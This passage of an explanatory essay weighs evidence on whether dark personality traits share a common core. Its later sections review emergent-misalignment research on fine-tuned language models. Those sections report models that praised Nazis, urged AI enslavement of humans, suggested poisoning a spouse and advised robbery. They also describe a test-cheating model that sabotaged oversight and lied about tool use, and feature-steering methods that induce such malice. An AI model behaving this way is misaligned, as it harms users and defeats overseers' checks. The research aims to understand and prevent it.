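Some of the correlation between dark traits may come from overlap between the questionnaires used to measure them. Horsten considers sadism, callousness and spitefulness almost indistinguishable in theory, and cites a latent correlation of 0.84 between psychopathy and spitefulness. Someone who agrees with the sadism statement "Hurting people would be exciting" can hardly deny the psychopathy statement "It's true that I can be mean to others."

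Differences in how readily people admit to unpleasant things could add to the overlap. Horsten acknowledges that self-report may have made D look more like Honesty-Humility than it is. In an unpublished study, the two were much less similar when participants had to choose between statements instead of rating each one.

Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019), in *Illuminating the ‘dark core’*, tested whether the general factor, D, was a quirk of one questionnaire. They measured each trait of the dark triad in 395 Germans with three different scales, using 130 statements in total. A model with D fitted modestly better than one with only the three traits, raising a common fit index from 0.98 to 1.00. All nine scales loaded on D at between 0.40 and 0.76. D is therefore unlikely to come from one badly written questionnaire. But every scale relied on self-report, so a general willingness to admit to bad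 behaviour could have produced the same pattern.

The best reply to this worry is that D is linked to cheating and generosity with real money, which a habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way would not explain. The reply is weaker for malice, because D is only slightly related to paying to harm a stranger.

Volmer and colleagues also found that scales with the same name can measure different things. The shortest Machiavellianism scale, whose items are about exploiting others, was not significantly related to the Machiavellianism factor and loaded most strongly on D. A longer scale includes the milder view that it is wise to flatter important people.

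A bifactor model is also very flexible, so a good fit is weak evidence that it describes the real causes. The higher-order model, in which D affects people's answers only through the separate traits, is less flexible because every statement measuring the same trait must have the same ratio of general to specific loading. Suppose sadism has a loading of 0.8 on D. Then 0.8² = 64% of the variance in sadism comes from D, and the other 36% gives sadism's own part a loading of √0.36 = 0.6. A statement with a loading of 0.7 on sadism must therefore have a general loading of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and a specific loading of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For a statement with a loading of 0.5, the figures are 0.40 and 0.30, so the ratio is 4 to 3 in both cases.

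A bifactor model lets this ratio differ from one statement to the next, so it can reproduce every pattern the higher-order model can, and many others. It therefore always fits at least as closely. Some of the better fit may come from chance similarities in wording, such as two sadism statements that both mention hurting.

A general factor can also fit very well when almost nothing affects all the traits. For example, nine dark traits might each depend equally on 60 influences, chosen at random from 100 small, unrelated influences on behaviour such as a hot temper, envy or boredom. Any two traits will on average share 36 influences, so they will correlate at about 36 / 60 = 0.60. Since this is true of every pair, one factor with loadings of √0.60 = 0.77 accounts for nearly all the correlations. But the chance that a given influence affects all nine traits is 0.6⁹, or about 1%, so only one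 of the 100 is likely to do so. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to Spearman's general factor of intelligence in 1916.

These possibilities have very different consequences for removal:

- If two scales measure the same trait under different names, removing one "trait" removes the other, because there was only ever one.
- If the correlation comes from a willingness to admit to things, removing sadism does nothing to spite. A treatment that merely taught people to give nicer answers would lower both scores and change neither trait.
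- If the traits draw on many overlapping influences, the result is in between. Eliminating all 60 influences on sadism would eliminate about 36 of the 60 on spite and leave 24.

### Traits that support one another

Dark traits could also go together because each encourages the others. People who enjoy others' pain have a reason to cause it even when they lose something by doing so. Someone who often manipulates people may come to despise them. In a network model, psychologists represent each trait as a node and assume that the nodes affect one another directly, with no hidden factor behind them.

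Removing one trait has very different effects if the traits form a network, each strengthening the others, than if a common factor drives them all. Suppose sadism and spite would each have a strength of 6 on their own, and each adds 40% of its strength to the other. Both then settle at 10, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. Holding sadism at zero lowers spite to 6. If a common factor had put both traits at 10 instead, holding sadism at zero would leave spite at 10. So in a network, removing one trait can weaken the rest even when the treatment affects nothing else directly. But the influence may run only from sadism to spite, in which case removing spite won't reduce sadism.

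To estimate a network, researchers usually calculate partial correlations, which show how closely two traits are related among people who are alike on the others. With three traits, the partial correlation of A and B, holding C constant, is:

(*r*AB − *r*AC × *r*BC) / √((1 − *r*AC²)(1 − *r*BC²))

Gojković, Dostanić and Đurić (2022), in *Structure of Darkness*, used this approach with 263 school and university students in Serbia. They measured the dark triad, two sides of narcissism and three kinds of empathic response. Admiration is the self-promoting side of narcissism, and rivalry is the aggressive side that puts others down. Cognitive empathy is recognising what others feel, and affective resonance is sharing those feelings or caring about them. Affective dissonance is feeling the opposite of the expected emotion, such as joy at another person's pain. It is the closest measure to sadism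 in the network, although it also includes anger at other people's enjoyment, which is nearer to spite.

Rivalry and psychopathy correlated at 0.58, but both also correlated with affective dissonance, which means taking pleasure in others' pain (0.76 for rivalry and 0.64 for psychopathy). Holding affective dissonance constant reduces the correlation between rivalry and psychopathy to (0.58 − 0.76 × 0.64) / √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.64²)) = 0.19. In the full network, which also holds the other five variables constant and shrinks small values towards zero, the connection was only 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. Rivalry and psychopathy therefore seem to be linked largely through affective dissonance.

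Gojković and colleagues describe affective dissonance as the most central node. It had the shortest average path to the other nodes and lay most often on the shortest path between two of them. Rivalry, however, ranked first in strength, which is the sum of a node's connections, ignoring their signs. The published connections add up to about 1.18 for rivalry and 1.09 for affective dissonance.

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate the result with 318 adults before turning to language models, and found a different centre. They left out admiration and rivalry, which reduced the network to six nodes. Affective resonance had the greatest strength, at 1.21, followed by psychopathy at 1.07 and affective dissonance at 1.00. In the Serbian network, affective resonance had been the most redundant node, meaning that dropping it from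 the analysis would lose the least information.

Lulla and colleagues nevertheless name affective dissonance as the central deficit and say they replicated the earlier finding. Their network results don't support this. Their case is stronger in a separate analysis, which predicted each person's overall dark triad score from all the other measures and gave affective dissonance about three times the weight of affective resonance. But a variable can be the best predictor of a total score without being the best-connected node, and neither fact shows that it causes the traits.

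The most central node also depends on which measures researchers include in the network. When Lulla and colleagues added behavioural tasks, with complete data from 277 people, the most central node was a score from a game in which players inflate a balloon for money and lose the money if it bursts. That score was probably central largely because the network included two other scores from the same game, and few people would conclude that behaviour in this game is the core of malevolence.

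A common factor would also produce a network. If one factor caused all the traits, any two of them would usually still have a partial correlation, because the remaining traits measure the factor imperfectly. The trait with the highest loading would also have the strongest connections. Affective dissonance or resonance could look central because it drives the other traits or because it is an especially good sign of D, but it would be a promising target for treatment only if it drives them. Both teams also measured everyone at roughly one point in time, and neither included separate scales for spite and sadism.

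### Common genes, upbringing and evolution

The traits might also have a common origin in people's genes or childhoods. Twin studies can test this by comparing one twin's sadism with the other twin's spite, both in identical twins, who share practically all their genes, and in fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that differ between people.

Suppose, with invented figures, that this correlation were 0.40 in identical twins and 0.20 in fraternal twins, and that sadism and spite correlated at 0.59 within the same person. Doubling the difference between the twin correlations gives the part of the 0.59 that comes from shared genes, 2 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.40, or about two thirds. The other 0.19 would come from experiences the twins did not share and any error common to both measurements. If the twin correlation were equally high in both kinds of twins, the family environment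 would be the better explanation. The calculation assumes that parents and others treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect these traits.

The same method can separate influences common to both traits from those specific to one. Suppose genes accounted for half of the variation in sadism, but only some of those genes also affected spite. The rest would affect sadism alone, so differences in them could change sadism without changing spite.

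In genetic research cited in Moshagen and colleagues' paper on Agreeableness, Krueger, Hicks and McGue (2001) found signs that prosocial and antisocial behaviour have separate origins. This suggests that antisocial people do not simply lack whatever makes others kind. If so, making someone more generous might do little to reduce their malice. But the research compared prosocial with antisocial behaviour, so it doesn't show how far spite and sadism share genes.

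Even a strong genetic overlap would fit several of the explanations above. Genes might affect D, which then affects every trait. Or they might affect only sadism, which then encourages spite, as in a network. In both cases, one twin's sadism would correlate with the other twin's spite, but removing sadism would reduce spite only in the second case.

Some psychologists look for the common origin of dark traits in evolution. Volmer and colleagues connect D with a "fast life history strategy", in which organisms in harsh surroundings put early reproduction and quick rewards ahead of long-term investment. Dark traits would then go together because impulsive exploitation sometimes helped our ancestors reproduce.

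This theory doesn't fit sadism and spite very well. Accepting a loss to hurt someone isn't an obvious way to get a quick reward, and Machiavellian people are supposed to plan ahead. When Horsten and colleagues from the D project measured the fast strategy with a 20-statement questionnaire, it correlated at only about 0.30 with the common core of the dark traits, which is about 9% of the variance. Critics of such questionnaires argue that researchers should also count things like age at first birth and number of children, so another form of the theory may still be right. Even then, explaining why the traits became common together in a population over many generations would not show that curing one person's sadism would affect their spite.

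## Whether dark traits change together in people

Most of the evidence so far compares people with one another, but treatment changes individuals. Traits that go together across a population don't necessarily change together within a person. For example, people who run a lot have slower resting pulses than people who don't, but anyone's pulse speeds up when they start to run.

The same could be true of sadism and spite. Suppose a psychologist scores three people out of 10 on both traits and tests them again a year later:

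| | Sadism, first year | Spite, first year | Sadism, second year | Spite, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cora | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

In each year, the two traits correlate perfectly across the three people. But Ann became less sadistic and more spiteful while Cora did the reverse, so the changes in the two traits correlate at −1. A therapist who knew only the correlation of 1 would have expected Ann's spite to fall with her sadism. The numbers are invented and extreme, but they illustrate that even a perfect correlation between people is compatible with any correlation between their changes.

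Correlated change is psychologists' term for the relation between changes in two traits. Olaru and Allemand, in *Correlated personality change across time and age*, studied it in ordinary personality traits over periods of up to 18 years. Correlated change is closer than a single survey to what a developer wants to know, but two traits can also fall together because someone has grown up or become happier.

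### The same people four years later

*Stability and Change*, by Ingo Zettler, Morten Moshagen and Benjamin Hilbig (2021), is the main study of how D and the dark traits change. They used questionnaires from 2014 and 2018 from the German panel that Horsten's team later re-analysed. According to a summary by Moshagen and colleagues, people mostly kept their rank order on D, and D predicted each dark trait four years later, often about as well as the trait's own earlier score did. They also report that individual changes in the traits could be traced to changes in D. Zettler, Moshagen and Hilbig conclude that D shapes how the traits develop.

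Horsten and colleagues found that D in 2014 correlated with traits in 2018 at 0.76 for psychopathy, 0.66 for spitefulness, 0.53 for sadism and 0.37 for narcissism. For each correlation, they left the predicted trait's own statements out of D.

Correlations like these could arise just because traits persist over time. If D and spite correlated at 0.80 in 2014, and spite in 2014 correlated at 0.80 with spite in 2018, then D in 2014 would correlate with spite in 2018 at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, even if D had no further influence on spite. That is very close to the 0.66 that Horsten and colleagues found.

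But in the German panel, D often predicted later spite about as well as earlier spite did. If persistence were the whole explanation, D would have done less well (0.64 against 0.80). The German result makes sense if D is the more durable part of each trait. Suppose that D doesn't change in four years and that spite has a loading of 0.80 on it, so 36% of the variance in spite is specific to that trait. D will then correlate at 0.80 with later spite. If the specific part in 2014 correlates at only 0.44 with the specific part in 2018, earlier spite will also correlate with later spite at about 0.80 (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.44).

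This supports the view that D is a real and lasting difference between people. It isn't especially encouraging for treatment, though, because the part the traits share would then change least on its own.

The finding that changes in D account for changes in the traits is more relevant to joint removal, but it mostly means that the traits moved together, because D is defined by what they have in common. Traits that strengthen one another in a network would also move together. With only two measurements, Horsten and colleagues could not tell whether D changed first or whether one trait changed and then affected the others. Nearly two thirds of the participants also did not return. The researchers used everyone's available answers, which works only if people's reasons for leaving are unrelated to how they would have answered later, once their earlier answers are taken into account.

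In the German results, narcissism fell more in men than in women, but Machiavellianism and psychopathy showed no such difference, which suggests that the traits don't change entirely together. The men's additional change was probably specific to narcissism, because a change in D should have been most visible in psychopathy, which is much more closely related to D than this measure of narcissism is.

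Larger studies of ageing also find uneven change. *Codevelopment of the dark triad and depressiveness from emerging adulthood to midlife* (Braig, Gonzalez Avilés and Neyer, 2024) followed 5,127 Germans aged 22 to 46 for up to four years, although only 29% took part in all three surveys. On average, Machiavellianism and psychopathy declined and narcissism did not. The declines were tiny. Average Machiavellianism, for example, fell from 1.76 to 1.71 on a 5-point scale, or about 7% of a standard deviation. Orth, Krauss and Back combined 51 samples with 37,247 participants and found that even the different sides of narcissism declined at different rates. Between the ages of 8 and 77, the self-promoting side fell by 0.28 standard deviations, the antagonistic side by 0.41 and the neurotic side by 0.55.

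Dark traits could decline by different average amounts and still have a common cause, since a trait that depends less on D should fall less when D falls. A more serious problem is that something other than D could change several traits at once. Braig and colleagues found that people whose dark traits declined more also tended to become less depressed, with moderate to strong correlations between the changes. A bad year might make someone gloomier, more callous and more willing to lie, and a better year might reverse all three. Braig and colleagues modelled each dark trait with depressiveness but not with the other dark traits, so they did not test whether this explains why the traits change together.

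It is also possible that behaviour changes first and the traits follow. *Disengaging from Evil*, a study of adolescents, used a model that can be written as:

later trait = *a* × earlier trait + *b* × earlier behaviour + remainder

A positive *b* means that adolescents who behaved worse at the start ended up with darker traits than others who started with the same traits. The study found this for antisocial behaviour in boys, but not in girls. Antisocial behaviour, dark traits and moral disengagement also tended to change together, although less so for narcissism. Much of the change was unrelated to any factor in the model, and friends or family trouble could have affected both the boys' behaviour and their later traits. Still, if behaviour partly shapes traits, changing behaviour might change several traits.

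### Practising agreeableness

Nathan Hudson, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, tested something close to this in *Lighten the darkness* (2022). According to the university's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits*, students with an average age of 20 said which of their personality traits they wanted to change, and Hudson gave them small tasks meant to change those traits. A student who wanted to be more agreeable might give money to charity instead of spending it, or ask a stranger about themselves. The 467 participants answered weekly questionnaires for 16 weeks, including the 27-statement Short Dark Triad.

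Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy all fell among students who did the agreeableness tasks, even those who had said they wanted more of these traits. Tasks aimed at the other four traits of the five-factor model, such as extraversion, did not lower all three, so the fall is unlikely to have come just from taking part in a study or answering the same questions 16 times.

The dark traits also fell by more than the students' gains in agreeableness could explain. This is some evidence against the view that the dark traits are just low agreeableness, although the tasks may have changed parts of agreeableness that Hudson's questionnaire did not measure.

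The tasks may not have caused the change, because Hudson matched them to what students wanted. Those who practised agreeableness had mostly chosen to become more agreeable, and might have changed without any tasks. The students also reported on themselves, and after four months of doing good deeds for a study, they may have been reluctant to describe themselves as callous, whether or not they treated people better. *Pandora's Box* (2022), a news column in a psychiatry journal, speculated that such exercises might lower the risk of severe personality disorders in children who behave worryingly. Hudson's result gives little support for this, because the participants were students whom nobody had assessed for a disorder.

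The people who most need treatment may not want it. Participants generally did not want to change their dark traits, and most of those who scored high wanted to become more Machiavellian. Many of the same people did want to be more agreeable. Hudson guesses that they would like to be kind but consider manipulation a useful way to get what they want. If so, therapists could offer to help them become more agreeable, and lower their dark traits in the process.

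Hudson's tasks targeted a broad trait, and his results suggest that treating general unkindness can lower three dark traits at once, at least in self-reports. He didn't test whether treating one dark trait alone, such as Machiavellianism, lowers the others, and he didn't measure sadism or spite.

### Treating callousness in young people

Clinical trials involve people with much more serious problems, and often use reports from others. Most of the useful trials study children and teenagers with callous-unemotional traits, which are a lack of guilt, little concern for other people's feelings, shallow emotions and indifference to doing well at things that matter. These traits are the emotional core of adult psychopathy, which many clinicians are pessimistic about treating.

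Perlstein, Fair and colleagues, in *Treatment of childhood disruptive behavior disorders and callous-unemotional traits*, combined 60 studies with 9,405 participants, who were about 10 years old on average. Treatment reduced disruptive behaviour about equally in children with callous-unemotional traits (1.08 standard deviations) and children without them (1.01), although the children with these traits behaved worse both before and after treatment. The traits themselves hardly changed, with an estimated reduction of 0.09 standard deviations and a margin of error that included zero.

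This is the clearest sign in people that harmful behaviour can change without the disposition behind it changing. A child may learn to stop hitting others because hitting no longer gets results, but care no more about them than before. The gap between the two figures is probably exaggerated, because many of the studies had no control group, and children who enter treatment at their worst often improve anyway. But it is hard to explain the whole gap this way.

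Treatments that worked with parents did somewhat better, reducing callous-unemotional traits by 0.21 standard deviations. Reductions were also significant when parents filled in the questionnaires. But parents in a parenting programme receive much of the treatment themselves, and some of the reported improvement could come from their seeing the child more warmly.

Waaler, Bergseth and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits*, reviewed trials with teenagers. They accepted only those that had a comparison group and measured both callous traits and antisocial behaviour before and after treatment. From more than 25,000 search results, they ended up with eight trials and 1,290 adolescents. To compare the trials, they calculated an effect size for each:

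*d* = (change in treated group / its initial standard deviation) − (change in comparison group / its initial standard deviation)

If the treated adolescents' scores fell by 0.5 standard deviations and the others' fell by 0.1, *d* would be −0.5 − (−0.1) = −0.4. A negative value means the treated group improved more. The table gives the values at the end of treatment, with an asterisk marking those that were statistically significant. Some of the questionnaires covered psychopathic traits more broadly.

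| Treatment | Adolescents | *d*, own report | *d*, caregivers' report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisystemic therapy, England (larger trial) | 584 | −0.12 | −0.37* |
| Multisystemic therapy, Netherlands | 256 | – | −0.21 |
| Functional family therapy, Norway | 159 | – | 0.07 |
| Multisystemic therapy, England (smaller trial) | 108 | −0.05 | −0.44* |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy, United States | 66 | −0.24 | – |
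| Coping Power group programme, Italy | 55 | −0.86* | – |
| Training in processing emotions, United States | 46 | −0.44 | – |
| Programme based on a theory of malevolence, United States | 16 | 0.90 | – |

Most of the differences favour treatment, but only three are significant. The differences also depend on who answers, though a real change in character should be visible to both the adolescents and their caregivers. In both English trials of multisystemic therapy, an intensive treatment that involves the whole family, caregivers reported a clear improvement and the adolescents very little. In the larger trial, this had reversed by 78 weeks after the start, when the adolescents reported a significant improvement (−0.27) and their caregivers almost none (−0.07).

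The only programme that explicitly targeted malevolence did worst, but it had just 16 participants, so the result could easily be due to chance. Waaler and colleagues also rated four of the eight trials as at high risk of bias because of missing results.

Two of the trials measured parts of psychopathy separately. In the Dutch trial, the effect was −0.21 for callous-unemotional traits, −0.19 for impulsiveness and −0.09 for narcissism. In the American trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, it was −0.34 for the emotional part of psychopathy and −0.10 for the antisocial part. All five effects were in the same direction, as a common factor would predict. But none was significant, so the trials can't show whether the parts fell together, or whether they fell at all.

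The trials also had conflicting results about who benefits. In the Netherlands, multisystemic therapy reduced aggression and rule-breaking more than the usual treatment, but only among adolescents low in psychopathic traits. In the larger English trial, the therapy was worse than the usual treatment for adolescents low in callous traits.

None of the eight trials measured enjoyment of harm. Callousness is closer to indifference than to malice, so even if a treatment made callous teenagers warmer, we would not know whether it would change teenagers who enjoy seeing others in pain. Waaler and colleagues note that antisocial adolescents with callous traits care more about dominance and revenge than other antisocial adolescents, but the trials did not measure the desire for revenge as a separate outcome.

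### The missing trial of spite and sadism

No published trial appears to have measured both spite and sadism before and after treatment, so whether the two can be removed together in people is untested. Hudson's study gives some reason to expect that a broad treatment would lower both, but the trials with children suggest that cruel behaviour could stop while both motives remain.

Adding two more questionnaires to an existing trial might not show whether dark traits change together, because the scales overlap so much. *Reimagining malevolence*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that attempts to separate sadism from psychopathy with current questionnaires have mostly failed.

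Behavioural tests would be better. Before and after treatment, participants could decide whether to pay to reduce a stranger's money without learning how the stranger felt, which comes close to spite without sadism. They could also decide whether to pay to watch volunteers hold their hands in painfully cold water, which comes close to sadism without spite. If a treatment aimed only at enjoying others' pain also made people stop paying to reduce the stranger's money, that would be good evidence that spite and sadism can be removed together.

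## How one internal feature was linked to broad malice in fine-tuned models

Researchers can come closer to such a trial with language models. Jan Betley, of the non-profit Truthful AI, and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They posted the finding in February 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

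### Insecure code and an innocent purpose

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that a hacker could exploit. None of the examples described the code as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, the resulting model praised Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

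The fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers selected and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. Even on the eight selected questions, most of the fine-tuned model's answers were not malicious. A person with a high score on a dark trait is usually more consistent than that.

Fine-tuning on insecure code did more than weaken the model's restraint. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, but it gave malicious answers to harmless questions much more often than "jailbroken" models, which were fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests.

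Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code as before, but the user now asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same answers that had produced malice before. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program suggests ill will or incompetence, but a teacher's request for one removes that implication.

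This control was less clean than it first looked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a few words about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% in GPT-4o. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same added words, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result, in which an instruction that mentions teaching a class on cybersecurity brings back a little of the misalignment. In GPT-4.1, at least, the innocent purpose seems to have confined the malice to certain contexts without preventing it.

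### Searching 2.1 million features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on data other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

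The researchers measured the effect with 44 of Betley's questions and had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 for evil. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers graded 4 or 5. An answer counted toward the score if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The score therefore combines many kinds of bad behavior and does not measure spite or sadism separately.

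The search for a cause began with a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token (a word or part of a word). Wang and colleagues trained it on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which is the model before OpenAI taught it to chat. They suspected that the concepts that matter form at that early stage. Then they ran the chat model on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculated for each feature:

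change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the features by the average. A feature's number is its rank, so feature #10, the toxic persona feature, had the tenth largest increase.

To find out which of these features affected behaviour, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 in turn. The steering equation from the first section needs only one addition, a unit for the strength:

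*h*′ = *h* + *α* *s* *v*

Here *s* is the typical length of an activation in that layer. In the first round, *α* was 0.4, so the push was 40% as long as a typical activation. The researchers applied the push at every token.

Next they took the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. This limit matters because a strong enough push along almost any direction will make a model's output incoherent. This left the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding them made the original model malicious, and subtracting them (a negative *α*) made misaligned models behave better.

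Feature #10 had the strongest effect. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. If feature #10 were the only source of malice, subtracting it should have worked on both. Subtraction is also cruder than ablation, which other researchers tried later.

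### What the toxic persona feature responds to

In ordinary web text, feature #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI published three examples. In the first, two German airmen in 1941 laugh about firing on a crowd in a market square. In the second, a character in a Harry Potter story plots to trap Harry into marriage. In the third, a man boasts of a four-step system for seducing any woman he meets. A psychologist might classify these as sadism, Machiavellianism and narcissism, respectively. A feature that responds to all three looks a lot like D, but three passages chosen for publication are weak evidence, and none is a clear case of spite.

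In chat data the feature responds to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without morals. It is more active on a randomly picked jailbreak of this kind than on a random harmless instruction 96% of the time, and more active than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. When Wang and colleagues added the feature to GPT-4o, the model wrote like a comic-book villain. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's life and death. The researchers call the feature a persona because they conclude that it represents a whole character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

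Feature #10's activation increased more in every model made misaligned by fine-tuning on wrong answers than in any aligned model. Averaging this increase over a single question was enough to classify a model accurately. The researchers had picked the feature using many of the same models, which weakens this evidence. A better test used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, yet feature #10 was more active than in a model trained without the cheating. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

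The researchers saw a similar pattern when they mixed good and bad training data, keeping the total at 6,000 examples and varying the share that was bad. Subtly wrong health advice produced misalignment once it made up 25% of the data, and insecure code only at 75%. But feature #10 was already substantially more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

The feature may have been detecting real misalignment that did not show up in answers to the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and it looked aligned on those questions even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they told it to write its answers as Python strings, as in the coding data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned at 20% insecure code, and some were misaligned at 5%. They did not measure feature #10, so it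 is unknown whether the feature tracks this hidden misalignment, but it would be easy to check.

After training GPT-4o on the 6,000 examples of insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it further on secure code, and about 120 examples brought the misalignment score down to practically zero. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Health advice has nothing to do with code, so this is one of the better signs that the various misbehaviours share something that training can switch off.

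However, on a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not returned to normal after 180 training steps, although the main score had recovered within 35. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature did not fully return to normal. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, even with 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned when the prompt included the request for Python strings. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

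### Nine other features

The toxic persona feature is the best known result of the OpenAI study, but it was one of ten features. The table lists them in order of how strongly they steer misalignment.

| Feature | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes |
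| #31, sarcasm and satire | Reports of what someone said sarcastically |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
| #340, "what not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| #274, conflict in fiction | Fan fiction |
| #401, miscellaneous fiction | Narrative in mixed genres |
| #249, understatement | Stories that play down something important |
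| #269, scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| #573, first-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Few of the ten features look like malevolence. Four are about sarcasm, and two more are close to it. The ten features' directions are more alike than those of random features, so the features may partly represent the same thing, but Wang and colleagues found that they are not equivalent.

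The features also have different effects. The researchers replaced the single score with a misalignment profile for a broader set of tests. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas a common cause of all misalignment should have increased both. The sarcasm and satire feature (#31) did increase factual errors.

Fine-tuned models also had different profiles, and none matched the profile of any one feature. The model trained on insecure code was less likely to give incorrect answers and more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy. Models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong answers tended to activate the features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, and they gave more absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong answers activated the feature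 for understatement instead. Behaviour that a developer sees as one problem may therefore come from a different mixture of features each time.

Wang and colleagues repeated the search on the version of GPT-4o trained to cheat. A feature for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at making the model sabotage oversight. A feature for deception was the second most effective at making it falsely claim to have used tools it did not have. The toxic persona feature increased sabotage but not these false claims.

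It is less clear how much this counts against a single factor of *malevolence*. Stating falsehoods is not a dark trait, and a single cause of cruelty would not have to make a model get geography questions wrong. The profiles also don't compare sadism with spite, which is the comparison that matters most here. The researchers chose their ten features by how much each raised a total score, much as Moshagen and colleagues chose the statements that best measured D. A feature that made GPT-4o sadistic but had no other effect might have raised the total too little to be selected.

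Other models show the same variety. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with public weights. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and compared it with a version trained on good answers to the same kind of questions, to exclude changes that any training on the subject would cause. From the 200 features that increased most for each subject, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant. They then steered the models with these features, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers.

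| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 25% |

In three of the models, steering with a single feature produced more misalignment than fine-tuning had. Features picked at random from the same top 200 almost never induced misalignment, with best rates averaging 0.2% or less, so steering in an arbitrary direction is not enough to make a model malicious. But only the feature in Gemma 3 closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. Of the 126 features tested, 25 could induce misalignment, and the three strongest in Gemma 2 led the model to give quite different answers to the same question. With one, the model said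 it wanted everyone to worship it. With another, it lectured about how men and women should behave, and with the third, it called for mass mobilisation.

Vetter and colleagues also found that subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment was not always a good way to reduce it. Subtracting the megalomaniac feature lowered Gemma 2's misalignment to nearly 1% in every subject, but subtracting the strongest features of Gemma 2 and Qwen did not work across subjects.

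Some of the misalignment also comes from weakening features linked to helpfulness. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Many of them respond to explanations and helpful advice. The one that fell furthest is especially active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherence below 1%. But turning such features down in an aligned model did little to make it malicious. In GPT-4o, weakening the helpful character makes it easier for a malicious one to emerge but is not enough to produce one. This resembles the finding that prosocial and antisocial behaviour in people may have separate origins.

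### Why bad advice would favour a bad character

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text and so has to learn what different kinds of people write, including villains. Chat training then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the usual speaker. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a worse character more likely, because such a character is more likely to give that advice, and the model also takes on that character's other traits.

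Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give this idea its clearest form. On their account, training a model to give an answer makes its assistant more like whoever would give that answer to that question. The reasoning resembles the updating of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a villain gives the answer / chance that a helper does)

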